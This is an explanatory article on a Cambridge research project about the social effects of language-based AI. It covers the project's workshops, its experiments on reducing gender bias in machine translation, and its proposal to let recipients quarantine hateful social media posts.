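# Giving Voice to Digital Democracies: the Cambridge project on the social impact of AI that uses language

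## What the project set out to do, who ran it and what its first workshops discussed

Giving Voice to Digital Democracies was a research project at the University of Cambridge on the social effects of AI systems that use language, such as voice assistants, chatbots and machine translation. It began in October 2018 at CRASSH, the university's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities, with money from a private German foundation. A professor of linguistics led it, with colleagues from engineering and computer science. Most of its practical work dealt with gender bias in machine translation, hate speech on social media, and how software might reply to abuse.

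*Giving Voice to Digital Democracies*, the CRASSH page that announced the project, introduces the subject with a voter who asks a phone, "Hey Siri, how should I vote in the next national election?" The team imagined two ways the assistant could choose an answer. It could compare the parties' manifestos with what it has gathered about the voter and name the party closest to the voter's values, or it could name the party that offers the best tax breaks to the company that made it. The voter would hear a party's name either way, and the team asked who would know if somebody had programmed in the second rule. An assistant advises one person at a time, so no outsider sees enough of its answers to notice a pattern, whereas a newspaper endorses a candidate in public, where rivals can attack the endorsement.

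The team called these systems Artificially Intelligent Communications Technology, or AICT. The programme for the first workshop, CRASSH's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, defines AICT as AI that uses speech recognition, speech synthesis, dialogue modelling, machine translation, natural language processing or smart telecommunications as its interface. The definition is broad enough to cover Siri, Google Translate and the automated Twitter accounts that spread falsehoods and abuse.

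The Siri example depends on someone intending harm, but much of the harm the project went on to study is unintended and comes from the way these systems learn. Developers collect a large body of examples, the training data, and a program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs resemble those examples. A language model is a program of this kind that estimates the probability of each possible next word from the words so far, and it produces sentences by choosing one word after another. A translation system does much the same, but also uses the source sentence.

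A translation system can pick up bias from how often words appear in its training data, even if nobody intended it and the program contains no sexist instruction. Suppose that in the training data the English word "doctor" is translated into German as the male *Arzt* 90 per cent of the time and as the female *Ärztin* 10 per cent of the time. The system learns roughly those odds. If it then always picks the likelier word, it will write *Arzt* every time the sentence gives no clue to the doctor's gender, so 90 per cent in the data becomes 100 per cent in those translations.

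CRASSH listed four research questions:

- What should an applied ethics for AICT look like?
- To what extent can developers rid such systems of social biases?
- How can the dangers of "dis/mis/malinformation" be reduced most effectively? (Disinformation is false and deliberate, misinformation is false but honestly meant, and malinformation is true material that someone uses to do harm.)
- How can ethical AICT have a greater positive impact on social change?

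Engineers were supposed to be able to use the answers. Marcus Tomalin, the project manager, told CRASSH that the aim was to develop "design protocols for more ethical AICT" with people from government, industry and academia. He expected systems built to those protocols to be more trustworthy, transparent and unbiased. The second research question is worded less confidently, since "to what extent" allows the answer "not entirely".

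### Money, people and dates

Erck Rickmers, a Hamburg entrepreneur in shipping and property, funded the project. The Humanities and Social Change International Foundation (2018), in *Initiative promotes humanities research into the societal challenges of our time*, announced that he would pay for four research centres, at Cambridge, the Humboldt University in Berlin, the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Ca' Foscari University in Venice. The initial five-year budget was in the tens of millions. The Cambridge centre was to study the effect of technical innovation on society.

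Cambridge was already choosing its projects by the time of that announcement. CRASSH's *The International Centre for Humanities and Social Change* required each team to include members of at least two faculties. Up to five teams could win up to £4,000 each to develop a proposal in the first months of 2018. After interviews in April, two would receive four years of funding from 1 October, enough for three postdoctoral researchers each. The winners were Giving Voice to Digital Democracies and its sister project, Expertise Under Pressure, which together made up Cambridge's Centre for the Humanities and Social Change, hosted by CRASSH. The centre wanted humanities scholars involved from the start of technological development, rather than supplying ethical "patches" after engineers had made the key decisions.

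Ian Roberts, a professor of linguistics, was principal investigator. Bill Byrne, a professor of electrical engineering, and Ann Copestake, a professor of computational linguistics, were co-investigators. Tomalin was project manager and senior research associate, and had worked on speech technology in the engineering department since 1998 while teaching philosophy. The two postdoctoral research associates were Stefanie Ullmann and Shauna Concannon. Ullmann had written a doctoral thesis on metaphor in political and media language about the Arab revolutions, using a collection of more than 11 million words. Concannon studied how people handle disagreement in conversation, and told CRASSH that it was less clear how people judge the credibility of a machine they are talking to. The team was unusually technical for a humanities centre, which helps to explain why it built and tested software as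 well as writing about ethics.

The project probably ended between late 2022 and spring 2024. Four years from October 2018 would have ended in autumn 2022. CRASSH records that the team ran a workshop in September 2021 on automating counterspeech, meaning replies that undermine hateful speech without removing it. *Stefanie Ullmann*, a profile dated 21 November 2022 from Eddington, the Cambridge district where Ullmann lived, still describes the project as Ullmann's current job (Eddington, 2022). By then the foundation had become part of The New Institute, a larger Rickmers venture in Hamburg. The New Institute's *Report for the Years 2020–2022* gives April 2024 as the end of funding for the Cambridge centre, but that date is not specific to this project.

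Some Cambridge web pages still list Tomalin as project manager, but they are out of date. His page in the directory of the university's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), *Dr Marcus Tomalin*, lists only one event, from June 2019. The postdoctoral researchers moved on. Ullmann joined AI4Trust, a European project, at Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, according to CSaP's *Dr Stefanie Ullmann*, and Concannon became an assistant professor of computer science at Durham University.

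The funder has closed too. On closing The New Institute, Rickmers (2026) wrote in *Founder's Statement* that it had only partly reached its goals and that its benefit to society was out of proportion to the money spent. Rickmers also complained that interdisciplinary teamwork had been hard to organise and that many scholars seemed to put their careers first. These criticisms cover ten years of spending across four universities and an institute in Hamburg, and Rickmers did not single out any centre. They are weak evidence about the Cambridge project, where linguists and engineers managed to work together.

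### March 2019: what would an ethics of language technology look like?

The project held three workshops in Cambridge in its first year. The first, on 25 March 2019, dealt with ethics. Olly Grender, a member of the House of Lords committee on AI, argued that ethics belonged at the centre of AI development and that people needed a grounding in both ethics and AI, so that developers would not build old prejudices into automated systems. Adrian Weller of Cambridge and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, worried about trust. Weller said that powerful systems can be brittle and make mistakes no human would, so people need a better sense of when a system is likely to work or go wrong.

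Two of the speakers proposed better documentation. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wanted every dataset to carry a "data statement" that records what the data are, whose language they contain and in what situation those people were speaking or writing. According to CRASSH, this was meant to help designers foresee how a dataset would affect their system, including whether it would reinforce an existing bias. For example, a company planning a voice assistant for Scottish pensioners would learn before training began that its recordings came from Californian students.

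Margaret Mitchell, then at Google, proposed a similar document for a later stage. A "model card" accompanies the trained system and describes what it is for and how well it performs, including for different groups of people. Mitchell wanted one because bias does not come from the data alone, so a data statement would miss any bias added later. Bias also interacts with the learning process at several stages, an effect that some researchers call "bias laundering" because human prejudice ends up looking like a neutral calculation.

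Both proposals are sensible and take little effort, but they work better against one of the two dangers the project had named than the other. They suit unintended bias, because a developer who wants a fair system has good reason to fill in the form honestly. They would do far less in the Siri example, because the company that makes the assistant also writes the model card, and it would be unlikely to disclose that it had secretly told the assistant to favour a low-tax party. Someone outside the company would have to test the system, or a law would have to compel disclosure. Even a developer who sees a problem in the data statement may have no better data to use. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy lists "dynamic data statements" among the subjects of Ullmann's later work.

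Developers can learn from documentation that a system treats people differently, but whether the difference is wrong is an ethical question. Melanie Smallman of University College London argued that the answer depends on the scale at which one asks it. Her "multi-scale" ethics holds that individuals, communities and vast corporations act in different ethical contexts, so something justifiable at one level may not be justifiable at another. For example, a person who lets an assistant choose the morning's news harms nobody, but if ten million people do the same, the company that runs the assistant has power over an election. An ethics review that looked only at a single user and device would pass the product. Smallman concluded that designers have to consider all the levels while they develop a system, which is good advice but leaves open what they should do when a system is justifiable at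 one level and not at another.

Tomalin made the most ambitious argument of the day, that traditional ethics is inadequate for AICT because it concentrates on agents, the people who act, and on their intentions and choices. Tomalin wanted an ethics that was also patient-oriented, meaning that it considered the people affected by an act. The test case was machine translation. When a system translates the English word "doctor" into the German word for a male doctor, it is hard to establish where in the system, or when, the "decision" was made. The engineers did not make it, and the people who wrote the training texts never saw the sentence. An ethics that begins by looking for someone to blame gets stuck here, whereas a patient-oriented one can begin with the woman whom the translation has described as a man.

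That is a real advantage, and it fits the project's later proposals well, such as its scheme for quarantining hate speech, which leaves the decision about a hateful message to the person who receives it. But knowing who suffered does not settle who must put things right, and a company might welcome a theory in which nobody in particular decided anything. Tomalin partly allowed for this by proposing an ethics that is not *merely* agent-oriented, and so still includes the agents. A harder problem is that there may be more than one patient. If a platform holds back a post, it spares the intended reader an insult but deprives the writer of an audience. Patient-oriented ethics covers both people without ranking them.

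Tomalin also wanted the framework to be "ontocentric", or centred on whatever exists, whereas traditional ethics is mostly anthropocentric, or centred on human beings. The philosopher Luciano Floridi had used the same two terms in describing an "information ethics" in which anything that exists can in principle suffer harm and deserves some minimal respect. The project may not have needed this part of the argument. The people in its examples are voters, women and the targets of abuse, and one can give full weight to what happens to them without taking a view on the moral standing of non-human things.

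### May 2019: gender

The second workshop, on 17 May, was about gender. Cambridge Language Sciences, the university network that advertised it, published the organisers' complaint that Siri, Cortana and Alexa "present themselves as submissive females". An assistant's job is to obey at any hour without complaint, and to stay polite when its user is rude. When the assistant has a woman's name and voice, a household spends years giving orders to what sounds like a woman who never objects. The fear is that people will carry this habit over to real women, or at least that it will confirm an old idea of what women are for. Whether the habit does carry over is an empirical question, and none of the day's six talks was mainly about voice assistants. If the complaint is right, though, changing the voice would solve only part of the problem, because the assistant's scripted replies would still be submissive.

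The organisers also pointed out that 78 per cent of the experts developing AI were male, a figure for which they gave no source.

The talks covered written language in more depth. Ullmann had examined the English–German part of OPUS, a large public collection of translated texts that developers use to train translation systems. The texts leaned strongly towards male forms, above all in the German words for occupations, and followed stereotypes of male doctors and female nurses, dominant men and caring women. In CRASSH's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, their report on the day, Ullmann and Tomalin concluded that training on such texts "inevitably leads to biased results". Ullmann had found the skew in the data, but the claim that it would inevitably bias systems was a prediction, and in its later translation experiments the project in effect tried to prevent such results.

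Dirk Hovy of Bocconi University argued that training data written mostly by women would serve both sexes better than data split equally between men and women, because a study of *Wall Street Journal* articles had found women's writing more varied overall. Hovy also reported that women use more intensifiers such as "very" and men more softeners such as "a bit".

Dong Nguyen, of the Alan Turing Institute and Utrecht University, was wary of treating gender as that sort of fixed fact about a writer. Nguyen had worked with TweetGenie, a program that guesses people's age and gender from their tweets, and concluded that people construct an identity as they write, so gender in a text is fluid and variable. This can be true alongside Hovy's finding, which is about averages rather than individuals. But Hovy's finding gives designers a reason to sort training texts by the writer's gender, while Nguyen's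 gives them a reason to distrust any system that infers a writer's gender from a text.

Heather Burnett, a linguist at the French research agency CNRS, offered an explanation for the overuse of masculine pronouns in English and French. People tend to see the women in a male-dominated profession as similar to the men, but are unlikely to see the men in a female-dominated profession as similar to the women. That would make "he" feel natural as a word for everyone in the first case, but not "she" in the second. Alison Adam of Sheffield Hallam University traced how feminist criticism of AI had moved from the difference between humans and machines to fairness and bias. Ruth Page of the University of Birmingham spoke about how Instagram users apply the word "ugly" to themselves and others.

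The closing discussion showed that all the speakers had been hindered by tools and datasets that recorded two genders and had little or no data on anybody else. This is a serious problem for an approach that relies on better data, because researchers cannot rebalance a dataset towards people it doesn't include.

### September 2019: society, and the White Paper

The third workshop, on 30 September, had the broadest theme, the effect of language-based AI on society. In a notice published by Cambridge Language Sciences, the organisers predicted that within five to ten years a new generation of assistants would influence everything from the heating to how people vote. Chatbots built on large language models reached the general public about three years later. The speakers were Maria Luciana Axente of the accountancy firm PwC, Trisha Meyer of the Free University of Brussels, Concannon, Ella McPherson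 and Jonnie Penn from Cambridge, and Sarah Connolly of the UK Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport.

In its account of the March workshop, which CRASSH republished, the team mentioned the UK government's forthcoming white paper (a statement of planned legislation) on online harm and said the project "has been involved in preparing that paper". Connolly's department released the *Online Harms White Paper* on 8 April 2019, as the think tank ISD (2019) noted in its response. In the white paper, ministers said they wanted Britain to be the safest place in the world to go online, and invited the public to comment.

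The project itself claimed to have been involved in the White Paper, but the claim is vague and could mean anything from drafting a passage to attending a meeting. It cannot refer to the public consultation, because the team made the claim before the White Paper was published and the consultation opened only on publication. Connolly's appearance in Cambridge that September is evidence that the department and the project were in contact, but it came almost six months after the White Paper and does not show whether the project changed the text.

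## Gender bias in machine translation, and whether to remove it before or after training

In 2019, an expert group set up by the European Commission published guidelines for trustworthy AI, which told developers to deal with biases in their data "prior to training". The British government likewise told designers in its June 2019 guidance to use only fair datasets. Tomalin, Byrne and colleagues (2021), in *The practical ethics of bias reduction in machine translation*, argued that this advice fails for translation, and that training a system on the biased data and correcting the system afterwards works better. Four of the five authors belonged to the Cambridge project. The fifth, Danielle Saunders, was a research student in engineering who built the systems.

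The team argued that developers should correct gender bias in a translation system after training it, rather than clean the data first. It reasoned that systems pick up the bias from their training data and can end up more biased than the data, and that systems less biased than the society around them would benefit that society. By its account, cleaning the data by hand is impossible, and automated cleaning makes the translations worse while hardly reducing the bias. Further training on a few hundred balanced sentences, known as domain adaptation or fine-tuning, reduces the bias a great deal with little loss of quality. The team had experiments to support most of this, but none for the claim about social benefit.

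### Finnish pronouns and German doctors

Finnish has a single pronoun, *hän*, for "he" and "she". On 11 February 2020 the team entered the Finnish for "*hän* is a doctor" and "*hän* is a nurse" into Google Translate, and got back "She is a doctor" and "He is a nurse". The team attributed this reversal of the usual stereotype to recent criticism of Google. Both translations were still guesses, because the Finnish sentences don't specify gender. *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* (Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues, 2025) reports that on 20 February 2025 both Google Translate and DeepL gave the stereotyped translations, "He is a doctor. She is a nurse."

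In translation from English into German, gender bias mostly affects nouns, because German has separate words for male and female members of most professions. The team's training data contained 17.2 million English–German sentence pairs from sources including scraped web pages and Bible translations. Ullmann analysed a random 5 per cent of it. In the English text, "he" occurred 38,990 times and "she" 11,068 times. In the German text, *Arzt* (male doctor) occurred 853 times and *Ärztin* (female doctor) 35 times, while *Ingenieur* (male engineer) occurred 451 times and *Ingenieurin* (female engineer) 6 times. For nurses, female forms were more common, with 64 occurrences against 7 for male forms. The paper's text gives the ratio for doctors as 38 to 1, but its counts give about 24 to 1.

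Many of those 853 doctors were probably not men. German writers commonly use the masculine form for anyone in a profession, and the data does not mark whether each use of *Arzt* refers to a man or to a doctor in general.

### Balancing the data before training

At five seconds a sentence, one person working nonstop would need five and a half years to correct the 34.5 million sentences by hand. The team therefore automated the corrections in three ways, each using a list of 104 English word pairs such as "he/she" and "son/daughter" to find the gendered sentences.

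- Downsampling deletes sentences. A program keeps a sentence pair only if the English half has equal numbers of male and female words. "She thanked the driver" goes. A sentence without any gendered words stays, because zero equals zero.
- Upsampling copies sentences. The program keeps everything and works out the skew, which is the total of male words minus the total of female words. It then goes back through the unbalanced sentences, adds another copy of any that bring the skew closer to zero, and stops when it gets there.
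- Counterfactual augmentation makes up new sentences. The program finds "He is a doctor" and adds "She is a doctor". The new sentence needs a German half too, and because a change of gender can alter several words in a German sentence, the team had its existing translation system produce it.

The team then trained a system from scratch on each dataset, keeping the design the same, and compared each one with a baseline trained on the original data. They measured general quality with BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely the output matches a reference translation. Even human translators rarely get near 100, since two good translations of a sentence usually differ.

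They tested how systems translate gender with WinoMT, a set of 3,888 English sentences such as "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the procedure". "Her" refers to the doctor, so a German translation should use the feminine *Ärztin*. Accuracy is the percentage of sentences in which the system gives that person the right gender. Half of these people should be male and half female, so the ratio of masculine to feminine translations should be 1.

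Two further scores show where the mistakes fall, and both should be near zero. ΔG is the system's score on men minus its score on women, using F1, a measure that drops both when the system misses women and when it turns men into women. ΔS is accuracy on stereotypical cases, such as male doctors and female nurses, minus accuracy on the reverse. Tomalin and colleagues reported these results:

| Training data | Sentence pairs | BLEU | Accuracy (%) | Masculine per feminine | ΔG | ΔS |
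|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (baseline) | 17.2 million | 42.7 | 60.1 | 3.4 | 18.6 | 13.4 |
| Downsampled | 15.5 million | 38.2 | 47.9 | 7.1 | 39.8 | 8.0 |
| Upsampled | 18.1 million | 40.4 | 62.0 | 3.0 | 14.6 | 17.5 |
| Counterfactual | 18.6 million | 41.1 | 59.1 | 3.4 | 19.0 | 9.0 |

Every attempt to balance the training data made the translations worse, and only upsampling improved gender accuracy, by 1.9 points. The downsampled system did slightly worse than one that made everybody male, which would get about half the sentences right. Its low ΔS should not count as a success, because translating nearly everyone as male leaves little room for stereotyping.

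The reason is that the program balanced only the English. It keeps "Engineers say" because the phrase has no gendered word and so counts as balanced, but the German translation, *Ingenieure sagen*, is masculine. Millions of sentences like this can stay in the data and teach the system the masculine form. A sentence about a minister and "her" resignation doesn't count as balanced, and when the program deletes it, the data also loses one of its rare examples of *Ministerin*.

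Upsampling shows the system more feminine forms, but they come from the same few sentences repeated, with whatever roles women had in them. That would explain why stereotyping went up. The counterfactual method uses a biased system to translate sentences about female doctors into German, so the new German sentences probably contain many of the old mistakes.

### Adapting the finished system

The alternative was to leave the 17.2 million pairs unchanged and briefly train the baseline system further. The team put each of 194 professions into the sentence "The [profession] finished [his/her] work", once with "his" and once with "her". This gave 388 sentences, few enough to translate easily into German. The extra training took less than a minute. Ullmann and Saunders, in *Online translators are sexist*, an article for general readers, compared it to an afternoon of gender-sensitivity training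 at work.

Accuracy rose from 60.1 to 78.3 per cent, and masculine translations outnumbered feminine ones by only 1.3 to 1, but BLEU fell from 42.7 to 40.8. Engineers call this loss catastrophic forgetting. Training on new material changes the network's weights (its internal numbers), including some that the network also used for other translations.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a standard way to limit the damage. It adds a penalty for changing the weights that mattered most to the original task. In its usual form the training process minimises

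L(θ) = L_new(θ) + λ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where L_new is the error on the new sentences, θᵢ is the current value of a weight, θᵢ* is its value before adaptation, Fᵢ estimates how much the old performance depends on it, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. An important weight stays close to its old value, while an unimportant one can move freely. With EWC the system scored 42.2 on BLEU and 74.2 per cent on accuracy, so it kept most of the gain and lost only half a point of general quality.

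Of the 194 professions, 86 also appear in WinoMT, so the system might simply have memorised the feminine forms it would be tested on. To check this, the team removed those professions and replaced them with sentences such as "The tall woman finished her work". Accuracy was then 71.2 per cent, with a BLEU of 40.6. About three fifths of the improvement therefore remained, which is good evidence that the system had learned something more general than a list of words.

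### How fair was the comparison?

Ullmann and Saunders wrote that adaptation improved accuracy about nine times as much as balanced retraining did. That figure fits the gain of 18.2 points with the shared professions left in and without EWC, compared with 1.9 points from upsampling. Without the shared professions, the ratio is about six. The team did not report a result that combined EWC with the stricter word list. If EWC lowered accuracy by the same four points there, the system would score about 67 per cent, which is still higher than every balanced dataset but lower than 78.

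The test also suits the method, because WinoMT and the 388 sentences are both artificial and both built from occupations and pronouns. WinoMT checks only the gender of the person the pronoun refers to, so a system that made both the doctor and the nurse female in "The doctor asked the nurse to help her" would be scored as correct. Real text is more varied, and the clue to someone's gender may come several sentences earlier. The paper discusses only English to German at length, although the team also ran experiments with Spanish and Hebrew.

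A deeper problem is that the adaptation set differed from the automated schemes in two ways. It was applied after training, and people had designed it so that every profession appears with both genders, which none of the automated schemes achieved. Tomalin and colleagues mention an experiment that helps separate these effects, in which Costa-jussà and de Jorge fine-tuned translation systems on gender-balanced sentences from Wikipedia. This correction also came after training, but the sentences were natural. Translation quality did not suffer, but accuracy improved only slightly and stereotyping increased sharply. This suggests that the design of the sentences mattered at least as much as the timing.

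The European experts could fairly reply that fine-tuning is also training, and that the 388 sentences are a debiased dataset. The experiments provide strong evidence against easy, automatic balancing of a huge corpus, but they do not rule out better cleaning. The practical advice still holds, because nobody has five and a half years to spend on that cleaning.

The team admitted that equal numbers of "his" and "her" are balanced only if there are two genders, and said that German lacked widely accepted forms for people who are neither men nor women. *Gender-fair Machine Translation* (2024) tested two commercial systems and six other neural models from English into German, and found that most gave mainly masculine forms and rarely neutral ones. The field as a whole has been slow to address this. Savoldi and colleagues reviewed 133 papers and found that 105 treated gender as binary.

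### Is data that mirrors society biased?

Tomalin and colleagues raised an objection to their own project. If most engineers are men, then data in which most engineers are men is arguably accurate, and removing the skew would bias it. On this view, people who dislike how a community talks should persuade the community rather than change the software.

Their reply was a "cautious form of technological utopianism". They borrowed the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek's idea of behaviour-guiding technologies, which are objects that steer what people do. A speed camera cannot stop anyone from speeding, but drivers slow down when they see one. Similarly, a translator that wrote *Ärztin* where it should might improve its users' linguistic habits. The team asked what evidence there was that less sexist software would make people less sexist, and offered none. They granted that a critic could call the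 assumption "quaintly naïve". The speed camera example gives it little support, because drivers slow down to avoid a fine and there is no fine for writing *Arzt*.

The team conceded more than it had to. Its corpus does not mirror society, since 96 per cent of the doctors in the German sample had the masculine form, while 45.5 per cent of Germany's doctors in 2014 were women. The objection also does not apply to the experiments. The pronoun in a WinoMT sentence shows the person's gender, so a system that translates a female doctor as the masculine *Arzt* has made a mistake, regardless of how many doctors are women.

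The objection has force only where the source leaves gender open, and there the evidence also goes against the mirror theory. Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026), in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, translated 1,827 sentences from Basque, which has no grammatical gender, into Spanish and French, and compared the results with official employment figures for the Basque Country. All the systems they tested, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek and Google Translate, used masculine forms more than the figures warranted. Women make up 96.5 per cent of Basque housekeepers, but on average the systems made housekeepers male roughly 85 per cent of the time, about 24 times as often as the statistics would predict. Nurses were the only group that several systems consistently made mostly female. The systems favoured the masculine partly because Spanish and French, like German,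 use it as the neutral form. In translations into Spanish, GPT-5 followed the employment figures most closely, with a correlation of 0.49, though the team ran it with reasoning set to the minimum.

*Gender bias in machine learning* (2025) sorts such cases into three categories. Translating "the plumber" as male is under-representational bias, because 98 per cent of British plumbers are men. Translating "the professor" as male is stereotypical bias, because only 56 per cent of professors are men. Algorithmic bias covers errors that probably come from the translation software itself. These categories help find causes, but they do little to help a female plumber who is translated as male, which would also be a harm under Tomalin's patient-oriented ethics.

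Gender bias in translations wastes people's time and money, which is a better reason to remove it than the hope of making readers fairer. For *What the Harm?* (2024), 90 people corrected machine translations to test whether the bias gives women a worse service than men. Savoldi and colleagues count the extra revision and expense of getting accurate feminine translations among the known harms. They also cite research in which masculine job titles reinforced readers' stereotypes about who belongs in a role. This gives some support to the idea that translations can guide behaviour, but the evidence is about job titles, and nobody has shown that a fairer translation system makes its users fairer.

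### Opaque data and large language models

In a book chapter, Ullmann (2022) took the argument about data further and blamed the pursuit of ever larger language models. Their training data is so large, and people have checked so little of it, that it becomes opaque and can easily lead to biased output. Ullmann and Saunders had earlier written that no human can know what is in hundreds of billions of scraped words. The data statements discussed at the project's first workshop are hard to write for a collection that nobody has read, and many companies do not disclose their data at all.

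This strengthens the practical case for correcting systems after training. It also exposes a weakness in that case, because a developer who can't inspect the data can find a bias only by testing for it. Gender in job titles is easy to test, but Ullmann's count also showed that the words most strongly associated with "girl" included "naked" and "hot". Correcting a system with 388 sentences about people finishing their work will do little to change those associations.

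The 2021 scores are out of date because they came from small systems built for one pair of languages, and large language models have since become the leading translators. These models learn mostly from text in one language at a time, so there are often no sentence pairs to balance, but the bias remains. *ConGA* (2026) found that two models translating from English into Italian produced too many masculine forms, particularly when the English was neutral or ambiguous.

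*Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) comes close to repeating the before-or-after comparison on language models. It compares the original Llama 2, the same model after further general training on translation material, and that further-trained model after instruction tuning, a late stage of training in following requests. When "they" replaced "he" or "she" in WinoMT sentences, the first two versions chose the masculine in Italian about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent after instruction tuning. Instruction tuning also raised accuracy on women from 23 to 52 per cent, but lowered accuracy on men from 81 to 73. The further general training had not improved any of these measures. These results fit the Cambridge view that the late stages of training are the place to intervene, although this tuning was not designed to fix gender bias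 and the researchers could not tell which part of it helped.

They also used a stricter test, which gives credit only if the model gets a sentence right with both "he" and "she". A model that makes every librarian female gets half the librarians right under ordinary WinoMT scoring and none under the stricter test. The tuned model's score dropped from 59 per cent to 37 per cent. The Cambridge accuracy figures used ordinary scoring, so some of the correct answers may have been stereotyped guesses that happened to be right.

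Deliberate fine-tuning still works, according to *Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025). Zahraei and Emami fine-tuned mBART-50, an older open model, on a few thousand examples from languages without gendered pronouns, including Finnish. It then used the right English pronoun 87.6 per cent of the time, against 35.4 per cent for a 2023 version of GPT-4. Its general translation scores fell slightly, as in the Cambridge work. The lead is so large partly because the reference answers translate an ambiguous *hän* as "one", which the fine-tuned model had been trained to do and GPT-4 had not. GPT-4 did slightly better on sentences where logic determined the pronoun.

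Savoldi and colleagues reviewed 133 papers, 51 of which proposed a remedy, and found that no remedy was clearly best. Most had been shown to work only on a narrow test or in a few languages. They doubt that a purely technical fix exists, partly because researchers do not agree on what an unbiased translation system would be.

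## Quarantining hate speech so that recipients decide whether to see it

In 2019, a Facebook user who received a racist message had to read it before doing anything about it. The user could then report it, one of about 15,000 moderators would check it against Facebook's rules, and the company would delete it or leave it up. Ullmann and Tomalin (2019) called this approach "Too Little Too Late" in *Quarantining online hate speech*, because the message has already done its harm by the time a moderator checks it. The approach also harms the moderators, who have to read this material all day.

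Their alternative came from computer security. Email filters often catch messages that are probably harmful but might not be, and can set these aside instead of delivering or deleting them. Microsoft's Exchange Online Protection, for example, gives each email a spam score. A company can have it quarantine any email that scores five or more, then delete it after 15 days. Ullmann and Tomalin wanted social media platforms to treat hateful posts in much the same way, but let the recipient decide what happened to them, in keeping with the project's patient-oriented ethics.

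### From post to alert

Their main example was Gus Kenworthy, an American skier who came out as gay in 2015 and then received homophobic abuse on YouTube. If a user called "White Dragon" wrote such a comment under one of Kenworthy's videos, quarantining would work like this:

1. White Dragon submits the comment.
2. A classifier, which is a program trained on posts that people have labelled as hateful or harmless, gives the comment a score between 0 and 1. If the score is low, the comment appears immediately.
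3. If the score is high, the platform holds the comment back and sends Kenworthy an alert. The alert gives the sender's name, the type of hate suspected and the score, displayed on a dial called the "Hate O'Meter".
4. Kenworthy chooses whether to read the comment and, after reading it, whether to let it appear. If he refuses, nobody else sees it.

White Dragon could also get a warning. *Are you sure you want to post it?*, Tomalin's article for the magazine Cambridge Catalyst, describes a message that tells the sender the comment may be homophobic hate speech and asks whether to go ahead.

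Platforms already had parts of this system. Twitter sometimes covered sensitive images with a warning that users could click through, and since 2015 Reddit had quarantined entire communities until they won an appeal to a human administrator. Ullmann and Tomalin's proposal would extend the idea to the text of individual posts and let users decide whether to read it.

### Three methods and the friction they create

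Many people besides the recipient may come across a public post, so Ullmann and Tomalin described three ways to decide who gets an alert:

- In the bipartite method, only the sender and the direct recipient get one. If both consent, everybody else can read the post without any warning.
- In the multipartite method, everybody else also gets an alert on first meeting the post, and has to consent before reading it.
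- In the elective method, users choose in their settings what they want protection from, such as racist or sexist hate speech, and get alerts only for that.

Each alert slows users down, which the industry calls friction. Suppose 10,000 people come across a post that its sender and recipient have approved. The bipartite method produces two alerts, while the multipartite method produces 10,002. Under the elective method, the number depends on how many of the 10,000 asked for protection.

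Ullmann and Tomalin therefore ranked the bipartite method as the one with the least total friction, but that friction can be spread unevenly. If 500 strangers abuse Kenworthy in one evening, each of them gets one alert, while he gets 500 that each require a decision. He would need some way to dismiss them all at once.

Ullmann and Tomalin also suggested that constant alerts might discourage people from posting hate speech, because dealing with them is tiresome. They did not test this. The effect seems plausible for someone who is angry and might calm down, but less so for a committed racist, who only has to click "yes".

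Tomalin returned to the subject in *Rethinking online friction in the information society* (2023), which sorts online friction into types, including "elective" and "non-elective". Tomalin argued against the technology industry's wish to remove all friction and called an entirely frictionless future "profoundly disturbing". Of the three quarantining methods, only the elective one lets readers choose their friction, which is a good reason to prefer it.

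### The hard cases

Suppose a neo-Nazi wants to post something antisemitic on another neo-Nazi's public page. Under the bipartite method, both get an alert, both consent, and anyone can then read the post. The method fails because the direct recipient is not one of the people the post attacks. The multipartite method would warn a Jewish reader who came across the page, and the elective method would do so if that reader had asked for protection.

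Quarantining a post deals with the insult but does little about persuasion, because the people most likely to act on the post are also the most likely to click through the warning. Ullmann and Tomalin acknowledged that extremists often recruit without using hate speech. The terrorist group ISIS used phrases such as "brothers rise up", which contain no hate speech for a classifier to detect.

For a child's account, parents would choose the level of protection and enter a password to inspect any post the system held, much as they can lock programmes on the BBC's streaming service. The parent, rather than the child under attack, would then decide whether to see a post. This is sensible for a seven-year-old but harder to defend for a gay fifteen-year-old who doesn't want a parent to read homophobic messages from classmates.

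Some hateful sentences contain no slur. The comedian Kevin Hart tweeted that if his son played with a doll's house, he would break it over the boy's head and tell him to stop because "that's gay". A keyword filter can't handle such a tweet, because "gay" is usually a harmless word. Ullmann and Tomalin used the tweet to show the limits of covering offensive words with asterisks, then proposed quarantining as an alternative. Quarantining removes the need to work out which words to hide, but the classifier must still identify the tweet as hateful.

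This is still difficult for classifiers. In *Tending to the Digital Commons*, Bethencourt, Connors and Schirch (2025) reviewed the use of language models against toxic speech and found that even up-to-date chatbots had trouble with sarcasm, implied hostility and deliberate misspellings. The test sentences in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026), a paper on implicit hate speech, include a remark that a woman who won promotion so quickly must really know how to communicate with male bosses. Each word is harmless, so the reader has to infer the insult.

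Ullmann and Tomalin's last case was a misogynistic meme that appeared on Facebook in 2013. Its text could have passed for light-hearted advice about family planning, but the picture behind it turned the advice into a joke about violence against women. They conceded that no text-based classifier would catch it. Many models now process images and text together. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) found that such models consistently beat those that used only one of the two, and that a text-only model did much worse than an image-only one. Researchers now also test general-purpose systems on hateful memes, including GPT-5.1 in *Beyond Hate* (2026).

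### Can a confidence score measure severity?

Ullmann and Tomalin wrote that the Hate O'Meter could easily take its reading from the classifier's confidence score, with 0 meaning harmless and 1 meaning extremely harmful. This is a mistake, because the score estimates how likely a post is to be hateful, not how harmful it is. A veiled death threat might score only 0.55, while a crude but fairly mild insult containing a well-known slur might score 0.99 because the classifier was trained on thousands like it.

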